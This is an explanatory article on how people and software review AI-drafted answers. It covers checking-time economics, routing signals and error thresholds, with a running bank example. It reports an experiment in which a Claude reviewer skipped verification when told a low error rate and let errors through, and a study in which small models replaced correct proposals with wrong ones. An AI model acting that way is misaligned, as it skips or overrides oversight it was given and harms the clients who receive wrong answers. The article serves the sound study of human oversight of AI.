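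People who had the purple marks took much longer and found no more omissions. A bank that wants to try highlighting should probably mark only the doubtful parts.

The result for omissions is impressive because they are so hard to find by reading a draft. But the blue list could include only what was in the prompt, so it would leave out the bank's waiver for bereaved customers if nobody had mentioned it there. Even with the list, participants picked up only about half of the omissions. Some may have thought the missing items didn't matter.

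The highlighting in the experiment was also better than a bank could expect to buy. A mix of software and people produced it, and the participants knew the tool was hypothetical. Real software would miss some errors and flag some correct text.

Unmarked errors could then become harder to catch, because the reviewer assumes unmarked text is correct. Suppose reviewers catch half of all errors without help. With software that marks 60% of the errors, they catch 80% of the marked errors but only 10% of the unmarked ones. The overall catch rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%, barely better than without the software. The researchers left some planted errors unmarked, but the article doesn't report how many of these each group found.

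Participants had hours to write and permission to ignore ChatGPT's text, but their summaries were still 60% to 80% identical to it. Highlighting also didn't make people feel more aware of what errors to look for. Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* reports that Gosline, the MIT researcher behind the experiment, takes this as a sign of overconfidence. It may just mean that people relied on the highlights to find errors. If so, using the tool would not make reviewers better at finding errors once it was switched off.

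### Warnings

A general warning is the easiest support to add, but usually among the least useful. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on AI advisers that organisations offer to customers, patients and staff, though most of the evidence came from similar tasks in other settings. In one study, medical students who saw the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were no less likely to take its diagnostic advice than students who didn't. In another, a warning about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but didn't reduce the influence of the false statements they read.

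That isn't surprising, since the same sentence appears above every draft. At best, it makes a reviewer stricter with all of them, and she will probably stop noticing it after the first week.

Some warnings work, however, including the accuracy warnings in the trial of physicians using ChatGPT-5.1. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) also cites an experiment in which a simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced reliance on wrong answers. A warning is so easy to add that a firm has no strong reason to leave it out, but the evidence is mixed, so the firm shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

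Targeted warnings look better. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which learning where a particular AI system tended to fail helped people notice its errors in three kinds of task. A warning to the bank's specialist might read: "This draft cites terms from 2026. Check when the client opened the account." It needn't appear on drafts about lost cards.

There is still little evidence for targeted warnings. Blanchard and colleagues point out that no study they reviewed compared high-risk and low-risk subjects within the same experiment, so it isn't clear that people check more carefully because a subject is known to be error-prone. The bank also has to find out where its system fails before it can write the warning.

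### More detail without more time

A firm could combine several of these ideas and show the evidence for every claim. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail, a tool that splits an AI answer into claims and matches each with evidence from the source documents. It marks unsupported claims and lists claims from the documents that the answer left out. In theory, it addresses most of the problems with a plain citation.

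Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers and engineers from NASA. Each edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words, one using PaperTrail and the other using ordinary links to the source text. The texts discussed four papers on Mars exploration that the participants didn't know well. They could also ask an AI questions, which it answered from the papers.

PaperTrail lowered participants' average trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but they kept just as much of the AI's text. On a similarity scale where 1 means no edits, their text scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links. They also found PaperTrail harder to use.

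Time seems to have been a large part of the problem. The researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each task, the system responded slowly, and more than half of the participants mentioned time as an obstacle. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Others complained about nested windows that showed only a line or two at once.

The similarity score counts changed words, not corrected errors, so PaperTrail may have led people to make fewer but better edits. It could also work better after a month of practice or on a faster system. But a reviewer with ninety seconds per draft would have even less chance to use it than these researchers had. If a bank adds an evidence panel and keeps the same time limit, it may make reviewers more worried without changing the letters they send.

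### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

The software can hide the AI's draft until the reviewer has answered the question herself. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, meaning a step that makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer.

In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tried three such steps. People decided before they saw the AI's recommendation, waited for it to appear, or chose whether and when to see it. According to Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, these steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best. *AI Watchdog* similarly finds forcing functions more reliable than explanations, but only for tasks with a single decision.

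A letter to a client is more complicated than a single decision, and the results for written answers are less encouraging. In a test fairly close to client services, Ashktorab and colleagues asked 34 IBM employees, about a quarter of them from human resources, to answer staff questions about topics like parental leave and travel. Each question came with an AI draft and the right company document, so there was no search step. Half of the drafts were wrong.

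Each employee tried one of three aids on half of the questions. Some wrote their own answer before seeing the draft, some read the document first, and some saw coloured highlights on the document sentences that most resembled the draft. The final answers scored about 5.8 out of 6 for quality when the draft was right and 4.3 when it was wrong. None of the aids significantly reduced that gap.

The aids may still help, because only about 11 people tried each one and the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The wrong drafts were also always for the same four questions, which may have been harder anyway. The employees were already fairly careful. They used some of the AI's text in 92% of their answers when the draft was right, but only 13% when it was wrong. They had a document of about 550 words beside them and instructions to check it, which helps. The 13% isn't the share of errors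 they missed, though, because an answer without the AI's text can still be wrong.

The most worrying result came from people who had the right answer and added the AI's wrong one to it. One reply told an employee that they could use the corporate credit card for a personal hotel booking, and then that they should use their own. At the bank, a specialist who had worked out £99 might send Mrs Hale a letter giving both charges. So after the reviewer has written her own answer, the software should show her any difference between it and the AI's, and make her choose one.

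Some employees disliked the extra work of writing first. "It's always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch," one wrote. The group that sometimes had to write first seemed to rely on the AI more when they didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. Users complained that the highlights nearly always marked the wrong part of the document. Software that looks for sentences resembling the draft tends to mark the wrong passage when the draft is wrong, as it would with clause 14.

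A lighter step may be enough. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested short questions with 214 people doing AI-assisted writing tasks. Before reviewing a draft, participants saw the AI's plan for writing it. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

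Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, and it didn't make the work feel more demanding. Doing both exercises was no better than that and may have been worse. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so their preferences again didn't match what worked best. The tasks didn't involve retrieved documents, and the question was about a plan, so the result may not carry over to a finished answer about a savings account.

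Still, the error in Mrs Hale's case was an assumption about which terms applied. A bank could ask its specialist for the one fact that determines this, instead of a complete answer. The screen would first show Mrs Hale's message and account record, and the specialist would enter the year the account was opened. The draft and its source would appear only after that, with the date of the terms next to the year the specialist had entered.

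Nobody seems to have tested this order, and the bank would have to know which fact to ask for, which would probably differ between a fee, a mortgage and a power of attorney. But typing a year takes a few seconds, and a specialist who has just entered "2024" has a reason to stop when the draft cites terms from 2026.

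## When is checking worth its cost?

The specialist can type in a year in a few seconds, but finding and reading the 2024 terms takes minutes, and she has other letters to approve. In a single-author preprint, Lijo, an independent researcher, offers a formula for how long she should spend on each draft. Nobody has tested the formula on human reviewers, but its mathematics is well established because it comes from search theory that the US Navy developed in the 1940s.

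### How long to check a draft

Lijo treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors and a ten-minute check finds 86%, so the second five minutes achieve much less than the first.

Repairing an error takes *R* minutes, and dealing with one that escapes costs *c* minutes. In Lijo's example, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, or ten hours to sort out a mistake after it has gone out. The best checking time follows in four steps:

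1. Each error the reviewer finds saves *c* − *R* minutes, here 590.
2. After *V* minutes of checking, the chance of finding an error in the next minute is about (*q*/κ)e^(−*V*/κ), where *q* is the error rate.
3. Another minute is worth spending if it saves more than a minute on average, which means that *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ × e^(−*V*/κ) is greater than 1.
4. At the start, *V* is 0, so checking pays only if *q* is above κ/(*c* − *R*). Above that threshold, the reviewer should stop when *V* = κ ln(*q*/threshold).

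The threshold in the example is 5/590, or about 0.85%. A draft with a 5% chance of being wrong is therefore worth checking for 5 × ln(0.05/0.0085), or about 8.9 minutes. This check reduces the average time lost per draft from 30 minutes (0.05 × 600) to about 14, counting the checking, the repairs and the remaining errors.

| Wrong drafts | Best checking time | Catch rate | Wrong answers sent |
|---|---|---|---|
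| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

### A better AI or an easier check

The last column shows that as the AI improves from 20% wrong drafts to 1%, clients receive just as many wrong answers, although the reviewer saves 15 minutes per draft. She stops checking when the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute, and that point is always 0.85%. Once the AI's error rate falls below that threshold, she doesn't check at all, and further improvements mean fewer wrong answers for clients.

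Making answers easier to check can reduce both checking time and the number of wrong answers sent. Suppose the bank prints the date and scope above every passage, and this halves κ to 2.5 minutes. At a 5% error rate, the best checking time falls from 8.9 minutes to 6.2, and the share of answers that go out wrong falls from 0.85% to 0.42%. If the bank instead bought an AI that made half as many errors, the best checking time would fall to 5.4 minutes, but 0.85% of answers would still go out wrong.

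Making checking slightly easier can make a longer check worthwhile if the error rate is less than about 2.8 times the threshold. At a 1% error rate, halving κ lengthens the best check from 0.8 to 2.1 minutes, and fewer errors escape.

Under the earlier models, a better AI would give clients fewer wrong answers in the signal detection example but more in Dell'Acqua's model. Lijo predicts no change, but acknowledges that this is untested.

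### What overtrust costs

If 10% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes only 1% are, she checks each one for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of answers go out wrong instead of 0.85%. She spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, including the time saved on repairs she no longer makes. Once the extra escaped errors are counted, however, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft.

If she underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* but still checks a little, the total loss is

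κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*).

Trusting the AI too little does much less harm than trusting it too much. A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is loses only 7 minutes per draft, all of it on unnecessary checking. But that reviewer approves fewer drafts per hour, so a bank that ranks its specialists by that rate could end up rewarding those who trust the AI too much.

### When looking longer doesn't help

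The formula assumes one error per draft, but a letter about charges, notice periods and tax could contain several. If there are two, and each is as hard to find as a single error, a reviewer who spends 8.9 minutes will find both only 69% of the time. She may also correct one and assume she has finished.

A bigger problem is that looking longer won't always reveal an error. The specialist can reread clause 14 many times and still find that it supports the £49 charge.

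The formula can allow for this. Suppose the materials on the specialist's screen can reveal only 60% of the errors. At a 5% error rate, she should now check for 6.3 minutes instead of 8.9, because she can find fewer of the errors. About 2.8% of answers still go out wrong, including 2% with errors the materials couldn't reveal and 0.85% with errors she could have found but missed.

In this version, halving the AI's error rate does reduce wrong answers, from 2.8% to 1.8%, because there are fewer hidden errors. Giving the specialist Mrs Hale's account record and the 2024 terms would help much more than allowing extra time, because those documents would reveal the hidden error.

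The specialist also needs to know the error rate for each type of draft, because an average could lead her to spend too long on some and too little on others. If drafts about lost cards are wrong 1% of the time and drafts about old savings accounts are wrong 20% of the time, the first warrant 0.8 minutes of checking and the second 15.8 minutes. Measuring a rate as low as 0.85% requires auditing hundreds of drafts, and the bank may have to repeat the audit when it changes the AI.

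Finally, the formula leaves out false alarms and bad repairs, so it makes checking look somewhat more worthwhile than it is.

### When the client pays for the mistake

So far, *c* has been the whole cost of an escaped error. But if Mrs Hale pays an extra £50 and doesn't complain, the bank loses nothing. Suppose an error does harm worth 600 minutes of staff time, but only 60 of those minutes fall on the bank, because most clients never notice. The bank's own threshold is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. With 5% of drafts wrong, it saves money by not checking at all:

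| Average cost per draft | With the 8.9-minute check | Without a check |
|---|---|---|
| To the bank | 9.8 minutes | 3 minutes |
| To the client | 4.6 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Total | 14.4 minutes | 30 minutes |

The bank saves about 7 minutes per draft, while its clients lose about 22. If an error that reached a client cost the bank less than the 10 minutes of work needed to fix it beforehand, checking would not be profitable for the bank at any error rate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the same argument about AI in general, predicting that firms will cut checking to the minimum if they don't have to pay for failures.

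The same conflict can arise between the specialist and the bank. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to rely on AI and how hard to check it. If her incentives differ from her employer's, she can sensibly check less than her employer needs, even without automation bias. In the model, a slight difference in skill at finding errors can determine whether a worker checks carefully or not at all.

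Penalties can shift the consequences of skipping a check back to the person who skipped it. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that court sanctions have done this for lawyers, though the court cases show that some lawyers still don't check.

When lawyers don't check their citations, the burden also falls on courts and opposing lawyers. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) finds that courts face more filings and more citations in each one. Verma describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a California appeals court declined to make a lawyer who had filed invented citations pay the opposing lawyers, partly because they hadn't alerted the court to the fake citations.

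### An experiment with an AI reviewer

Lijo tested part of his theory on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs that each contained nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. Some briefs had one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs were wrong.

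When Lijo limited the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. This fits the idea that each extra check achieves less than the last. But nine lookups are enough to check every figure in a brief that has nine, so the test can't confirm that a steady share of errors gets through.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but without the gradual increase the formula predicts. In 96% of reviews, it looked up either nothing or all nine figures. It looked up nothing in three-quarters of the reviews at a 2% error rate, and all nine figures in every review at 10% or above.

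Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs, 12 of them wrong, and told it the error rate was 3%. It looked up nothing in 29 reviews and missed nine of the 12 errors. When he gave it the true rate of 30%, it caught all 12. Using the stated time values, overtrust saved an average of 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes per brief from missed errors.

Lijo warned the reviewer to treat claims about the AI's track record as unverified, but this barely helped, and seven of the 12 errors still got through. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so it missed errors only because it hadn't looked up the relevant lines.

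The experiment shows that trusting answers too much can save time but give worse results, at least for one AI model whose instructions stated its costs. It doesn't show that people behave this way. A human reviewer gets tired, rarely knows the error rate, and may overlook a wrong figure even with the right one beside it. The experiment also had only 540 sessions, and Lijo used Claude to help run it and prepare the paper. He fixed the main predictions beforehand and published the logs, so other researchers can check his analysis.

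The experiment also included a review that wasn't worth its cost. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 20 briefs and Sonnet checked every line, but there was nothing to correct. This took 3.2 times as long and cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, which also produced no errors.

### Time spent on patient messages

The best measurements of human reviewers' time come from hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts they saw. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, a saving of about 7%.

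The 24-second saving applies only to the drafts that clinicians used. Averaged over all the drafts they saw, the saving is less than five seconds per draft, and it would disappear if they spent six seconds on each draft they rejected. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports the researchers' estimate that reading both the message and the draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. Clinicians also chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts mainly for messages that were quick to answer anyway.

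Using the Dutch hospital's logs, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that clinicians who kept at least a tenth of a draft's wording spent a median of 53 seconds reading before they replied, compared with 34 seconds for those who started with a blank page. The clinicians who used the draft then wrote faster, taking 74 seconds instead of 88. The total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

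*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* describes an early American pilot that also found no change in reading, writing or total reply time, although clinicians reported less strain. Editing may be less tiring than writing even when it isn't faster. That could be a good reason to keep the tool, even though it wouldn't free up time for more patients.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a study from Dartmouth College, used software to compare AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves, and counted what someone would have to add or delete. The study has attracted attention for suggesting that editing can take longer than writing, but it didn't measure time. The researchers collected 146,000 conversations, used nearly all of them to train models, and tested the drafts on a few hundred messages.

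The best drafts would have saved clinicians about 25% of their edits, close to the 24% that one clinician's reply would have saved another. Much of the predicted editing therefore reflects differences of judgement and style, and real clinicians might have accepted many of these drafts unchanged.

Some of the differences mattered. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea. The AI suggested her acid reflux drug might require a change in diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, thinks editing 75% of a draft may take longer than starting again. He guesses that less than 30% must need editing for the draft to bring a substantial benefit. The team plans to measure the time next.

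AI-drafted clinic notes have done better at saving time. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies that included the time spent editing, and 16 found a clear saving. The exception measured replies to patient messages. The pooled results suggest that less favourable studies are missing, so the estimated average saving is probably too high.

The difference between notes and messages makes sense, because a note can be long and the doctor has just heard the consultation it describes. Dutch clinicians who wrote messages without a draft typically wrote only 34 words, so a draft could save them little typing and gave them something extra to read. *The Checking Problem* (2026) similarly argues that reviewing every output in regulated firms is worthwhile when checking takes much less effort than producing the answer, but not when it takes nearly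 as much thought.

### Time in consulting, law and customer support

Checking also limits how much time even a perfect AI could save. Lijo applies this to GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft. If every draft were instant and flawless but experts still reviewed them all, the work would be at most 3.7 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement described leading models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counted only the time the AI took to produce its output.

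Lijo also weighs the errors in the Boston Consulting Group experiment against the time saved. On the task that the AI handled badly, consultants without it took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per answer but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so using the AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct (11.5/0.245). Correcting wrong advice that a client has acted on will usually take longer than that.

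The best legal evidence is more encouraging, and it does involve retrieval. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to review debt cases from a Los Angeles court. The students read files averaging about 55 pages and decided whether each case met a list of legal requirements. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the file.

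Students with the AI were 26% faster per requirement and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. They gained most when they would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact. For example, they took 34% less time to find the date of the last payment and made 47% fewer errors. Checking a quoted date takes much less time than finding it, which is what Lijo means by a low κ.

However, most of the gain in accuracy came from the AI. On its own, it was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement. Students who used it scored at most three points higher than the AI alone, and slightly lower on one requirement. The students had up to ten minutes per case, whereas the court's own lawyers average four.

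A less reliable tool can require so much checking that it isn't worth using. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders asked 100 questions of NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, and found problems in 66% of the answers. If all of these problems were errors that mattered, a defender using Lijo's example values should spend about 22 minutes checking each answer, and might do better to research the question from scratch. Some of the answers were only incomplete or wordy, though, so the checking time would be shorter.

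The largest trial, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), studied 5,940 fairly new customer support agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024. Alibaba randomly gave about half of them an AI that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send, edit or ignore its suggestions. The paper doesn't describe the AI searching documents.

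Access to the AI shortened chats by 1.1%, or about five seconds. The effect was small partly because agents used the AI in only about a fifth of chats. Customers gave slightly better ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Repeat contacts are a rough measure of errors that agents missed, since some customers give up after a wrong answer and others return because they dislike a correct one.

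The best agents did worse with access to the AI, which the averages don't show. Among the fifth of agents with the highest previous ratings, access lowered ratings by 0.28 points out of 5 and raised repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. These agents didn't finish their chats significantly faster. Ni and colleagues found that when they used the AI, they spent longer in other customers' chats and took longer to reply, which may explain the decline.

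## Can software choose which answers a person must review?

If software is to choose which drafts go to a person, as it now seems to do in Caddy, it needs a signal that separates risky drafts from safe ones. Designers have several to choose from:

| Signal | The software flags a draft when | Mrs Hale's £49 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Citation lookup | A link or reference leads nowhere | Passes, because clause 14 exists |
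| Support check | A claim doesn't follow from its passage | Passes, because clause 14 sets the charge at 90 days' interest |
| Retrieval score | No passage closely matches the question | Probably passes, because clause 14 is about early withdrawals |
| Agreement | The model gives different answers when asked again | Probably passes, because each attempt would rely on clause 14 |
| Stated confidence | The model reports low confidence | Probably passes |
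| Fixed rule | The topic or the stakes are on a list | Flagged, if the list includes accounts opened before 2026 |

Only the fixed rule is likely to stop Mrs Hale's draft, and only because the person who wrote the rule knew about the 2024 terms. The other signals can sometimes catch problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. For example, a question about transfers to Peru would get a low retrieval score if no document covered them. But a high score shows only that a passage resembles the question.

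The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat's router uses a model to classify each message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that published guidance can answer, and then to pick a response strategy from a fixed set. Automated monitoring of the live service also flags possible quality problems for staff to look at, but only after the user has received the answer.

Rules can also account for the stakes. A bank might have a person review every draft about a power of attorney, even when the model's confidence score is high. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows mathematically that one confidence threshold generally can't suit every item when some errors do more harm than others and reviewers differ in skill.

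### Checking a draft claim by claim

Support checking is the most developed of these signals. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, which a bank could apply like this:

1. Split the draft into claims that can each be true or false on their own. "An early withdrawal will cost you 90 days' interest, about £49" contains two.
2. Find the retrieved passages that bear on each claim.
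3. Label each claim as supported by the passages, refuted by them, or neither.
4. Flag the draft if any claim is refuted or lacks support.

The third label matters because a claim without support may still be true. A reviewer can use the passage to correct a refuted claim, but has to search elsewhere to check an unsupported one.

The last step makes long letters less likely to pass. If the software wrongly rejects 2% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 18% of letters that contain ten claims, all sound (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

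*PANINI-DR* (2026) used a current version of this procedure to audit AI research systems. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, split the answers into claims. Another, GPT-5.6 Terra, checked each claim against the evidence in overlapping stretches of 80,000 characters and accepted it if at least one stretch supported it. A claim stating a general rule could therefore pass even if another stretch contained an exception.

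Researchers test such checkers on answers that people have already labelled. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for one verdict per answer, without training it for the task. They used two collections of retrieval-based answers, their own TRIVIA+ and the older RAGTruth. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) trained a small model, Llama 2, on part of RAGTruth. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked answers claim by claim.

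| Checker and test | Unsupported answers flagged | Sound answers flagged (derived) | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TRIVIA+ | 82% | 29% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RAGTruth questions | 86% | 21% | 48% |
| Trained Llama 2, RAGTruth | 79% | 10% | 81% |
| RT4CHART, 408 relabelled RAGTruth answers | 72% | Can't be derived | 85% |

The Llama 2 figures come from the best of five training runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better. *SIRIN* (2026) measured how often a checker ranks an unsupported answer in RAGTruth as more suspect than a supported one, where guessing would score 50%. A small model trained on labelled answers scored 92–94%, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 82–89% without that training. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) similarly found small trained checkers promising but weak on claims that required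 complex reasoning. The strongest general models did very well when the prompt included a few examples.

These scores are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. Yu and colleagues relabelled RAGTruth and found 1.68 times as many unsupported answers as in the original labels. In the TRIVIA+ project, individual labellers were correct about 77% of the time, even after training.

Longer sources also lowered Claude's score on a measure that combines the second and last columns of the table, from 0.71 for texts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for texts over 5,000. A bank's terms and conditions are usually much longer than 5,000 characters.

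A firm should be wary of demonstrations that use made-up errors. A trained checker in the same study scored 0.996 on errors a model produced on request, but only 0.66–0.67 on errors that arose naturally.

Support checking also tends to miss omissions. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a terse answer can score as fully supported even when it leaves out important information. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested an AI checker on chains of reasoning, not retrieval-based answers. The checker found contradictions in every attempt but omissions in only 28%. Telling it to look for omissions raised its catch rate to 90%, but it then also flagged half of the sound chains.

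The software should leave the correction to a person. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) gave two small models authority to review and replace proposals in synthetic decision tasks. Each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with incorrect ones. When given an explicit option to keep the proposal, one model kept all 48 correct ones and the other replaced all 48.

### Does the model know when it's wrong?

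Asking a model how confident it is takes little effort, but the answer isn't very informative. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The systems searched the records and stated their confidence in each answer. In half of the cases, the researchers measured how often a system was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. The scores ranged from 56% to 71%. The reviewer in the earlier signal detection example would score 92%.

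More accurate systems were no better at this. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so a threshold could barely separate its answers.

Asking the same question several times is another way to measure confidence. A model that is guessing may give different answers, but the method misses errors that the model repeats, such as misreading a table the same way each time. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this with three small models and about 6,100 questions on company filings. The models were given the relevant excerpt, so they didn't have to search for it. When all eight repeat answers matched the original, 15–23% of the answers were still wrong.

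In 27% to 38% of these confident errors, the model left out a figure the calculation needed, for example because it had read the wrong item or year. Mrs Hale's error is similar.

Wang then supposed that reviewers could check 20% of the answers. Choosing them at random would catch 20% of the errors. Choosing them by confidence signals that take little compute, such as the model's own true-or-false verdict on its answer, caught 32–38% of all errors but only 7–25% of the confident ones. With Llama 3.1, this method caught only 7–11% of the confident errors, fewer than random choice would.

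A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, caught 26–40% of the confident errors. But a firm can use a probe only if it runs the model itself, and Wang's probes did poorly when trained on one set of financial questions and tested on another.

### Setting the threshold

Whatever signal the software uses, someone has to decide how suspicious a draft must look before it goes to a person. A strict threshold lets few answers skip review, but a smaller share of them are wrong. In Chatrath and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 5 was wrong on 27.5% of the cases used to set thresholds, and on 16.3% of the half it was most confident about. Reviewing only the less confident half would therefore still leave a high error rate in the rest.

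*Pinocchio* (2026) sorted answers to benchmark questions into three tiers by confidence, and the safest tier still held 7–12% of all errors. To reach 95% accuracy, reviewers would have had to check 78–79% of the answers.

To set a threshold on the software's score, a firm needs drafts that experts have already marked right or wrong. For each possible threshold, it calculates the share of drafts that would be sent without review and the error rate among those drafts. It then picks the threshold that sends the most drafts while keeping the error rate within its limit. The firm has to test that threshold on new labelled drafts, because the threshold that did best on the first set may have done so partly by luck.

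Chatrath and colleagues used 375 cases to choose a threshold and another 375 to test it. They wanted to be 95% confident that the whole system, including human review, met its accuracy target. Only 46% of the thresholds passed when they aimed exactly at the target. Aiming five points higher raised that to 95%.

Chatrath and colleagues also found that two systems of equal accuracy can need different amounts of review. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were each right on about 73% of the cases used to set the thresholds, but reaching a 76% target took review of 39% of GPT-5.4's answers and 30% of Sonnet's. However, nobody reviewed any answers in this study, and the researchers assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. GPT-5.4's arrangement would fail if the real figure were below about 81%, which seems quite possible given how often reviewers miss errors.

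### What an error guarantee requires

Some methods go further and guarantee a limit on errors. These methods, often called "conformal", use labelled examples to choose a threshold that allows for the possibility that the examples are unrepresentative by chance. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes a version that uses an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still reasonably consistent with the examples.

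Suppose 870 labelled drafts pass a threshold that the bank fixed beforehand, and 15 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 1.7%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 2.6%, so the bank can't guarantee a 2% limit with this threshold, though it could guarantee 3%.

The guarantee can be expensive. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a filter removed doubtful claims from answers by a small model:

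| Target for fully supported answers | Fully supported | Answers with anything left in them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | All |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 96% | 21% |

At the strictest setting, four clients in five would get an empty reply, so a person would have to answer them.

The guarantee also holds only if future questions are drawn from the same mix as the labelled ones. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, set a threshold for a 5% risk on one type of problem. When it applied that threshold to another type, the risk was 14.8%. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) also found that accuracy could drop below the guaranteed level when the examples came from a different source.

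Moving a threshold to a different collection of documents sometimes does little damage. *CARE* (2026), which tested AI summaries of medical documents, did this 20 times. The omission rate stayed within the 15% limit 19 times and reached 15.5% once. But the thresholds were set cautiously, and *CARE* still recommends recalibrating when the type of document changes.

The arrival of the bank's 2026 terms was a change of this kind. If the bank had set its threshold in December 2025, none of its labelled drafts would have quoted 2026 terms to a customer with a 2024 account, so the guarantee would have lapsed in January with no visible sign.

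### A thousand drafts

Routing can let fewer errors through than reviewing everything, even though nobody reads most of the drafts. Suppose a bank has 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong. Its software flags 70% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the right ones:

- The reviewer receives 35 wrong drafts (0.7 × 50) and 95 right ones (0.1 × 950).
- That makes 130 drafts, of which 27% are wrong.
- If she catches 80% of the errors in front of her, she stops 28 and misses seven.
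- Another 15 wrong drafts go out unflagged, so 22 errors escape in total.

If she reviewed all 1,000 drafts and caught half the errors, 25 would escape.

The software's assumed performance is close to that of the trained Llama 2 checker, which flagged 79% of unsupported answers and 10% of sound ones. The assumption is still generous, because an answer can be fully supported and still be wrong.

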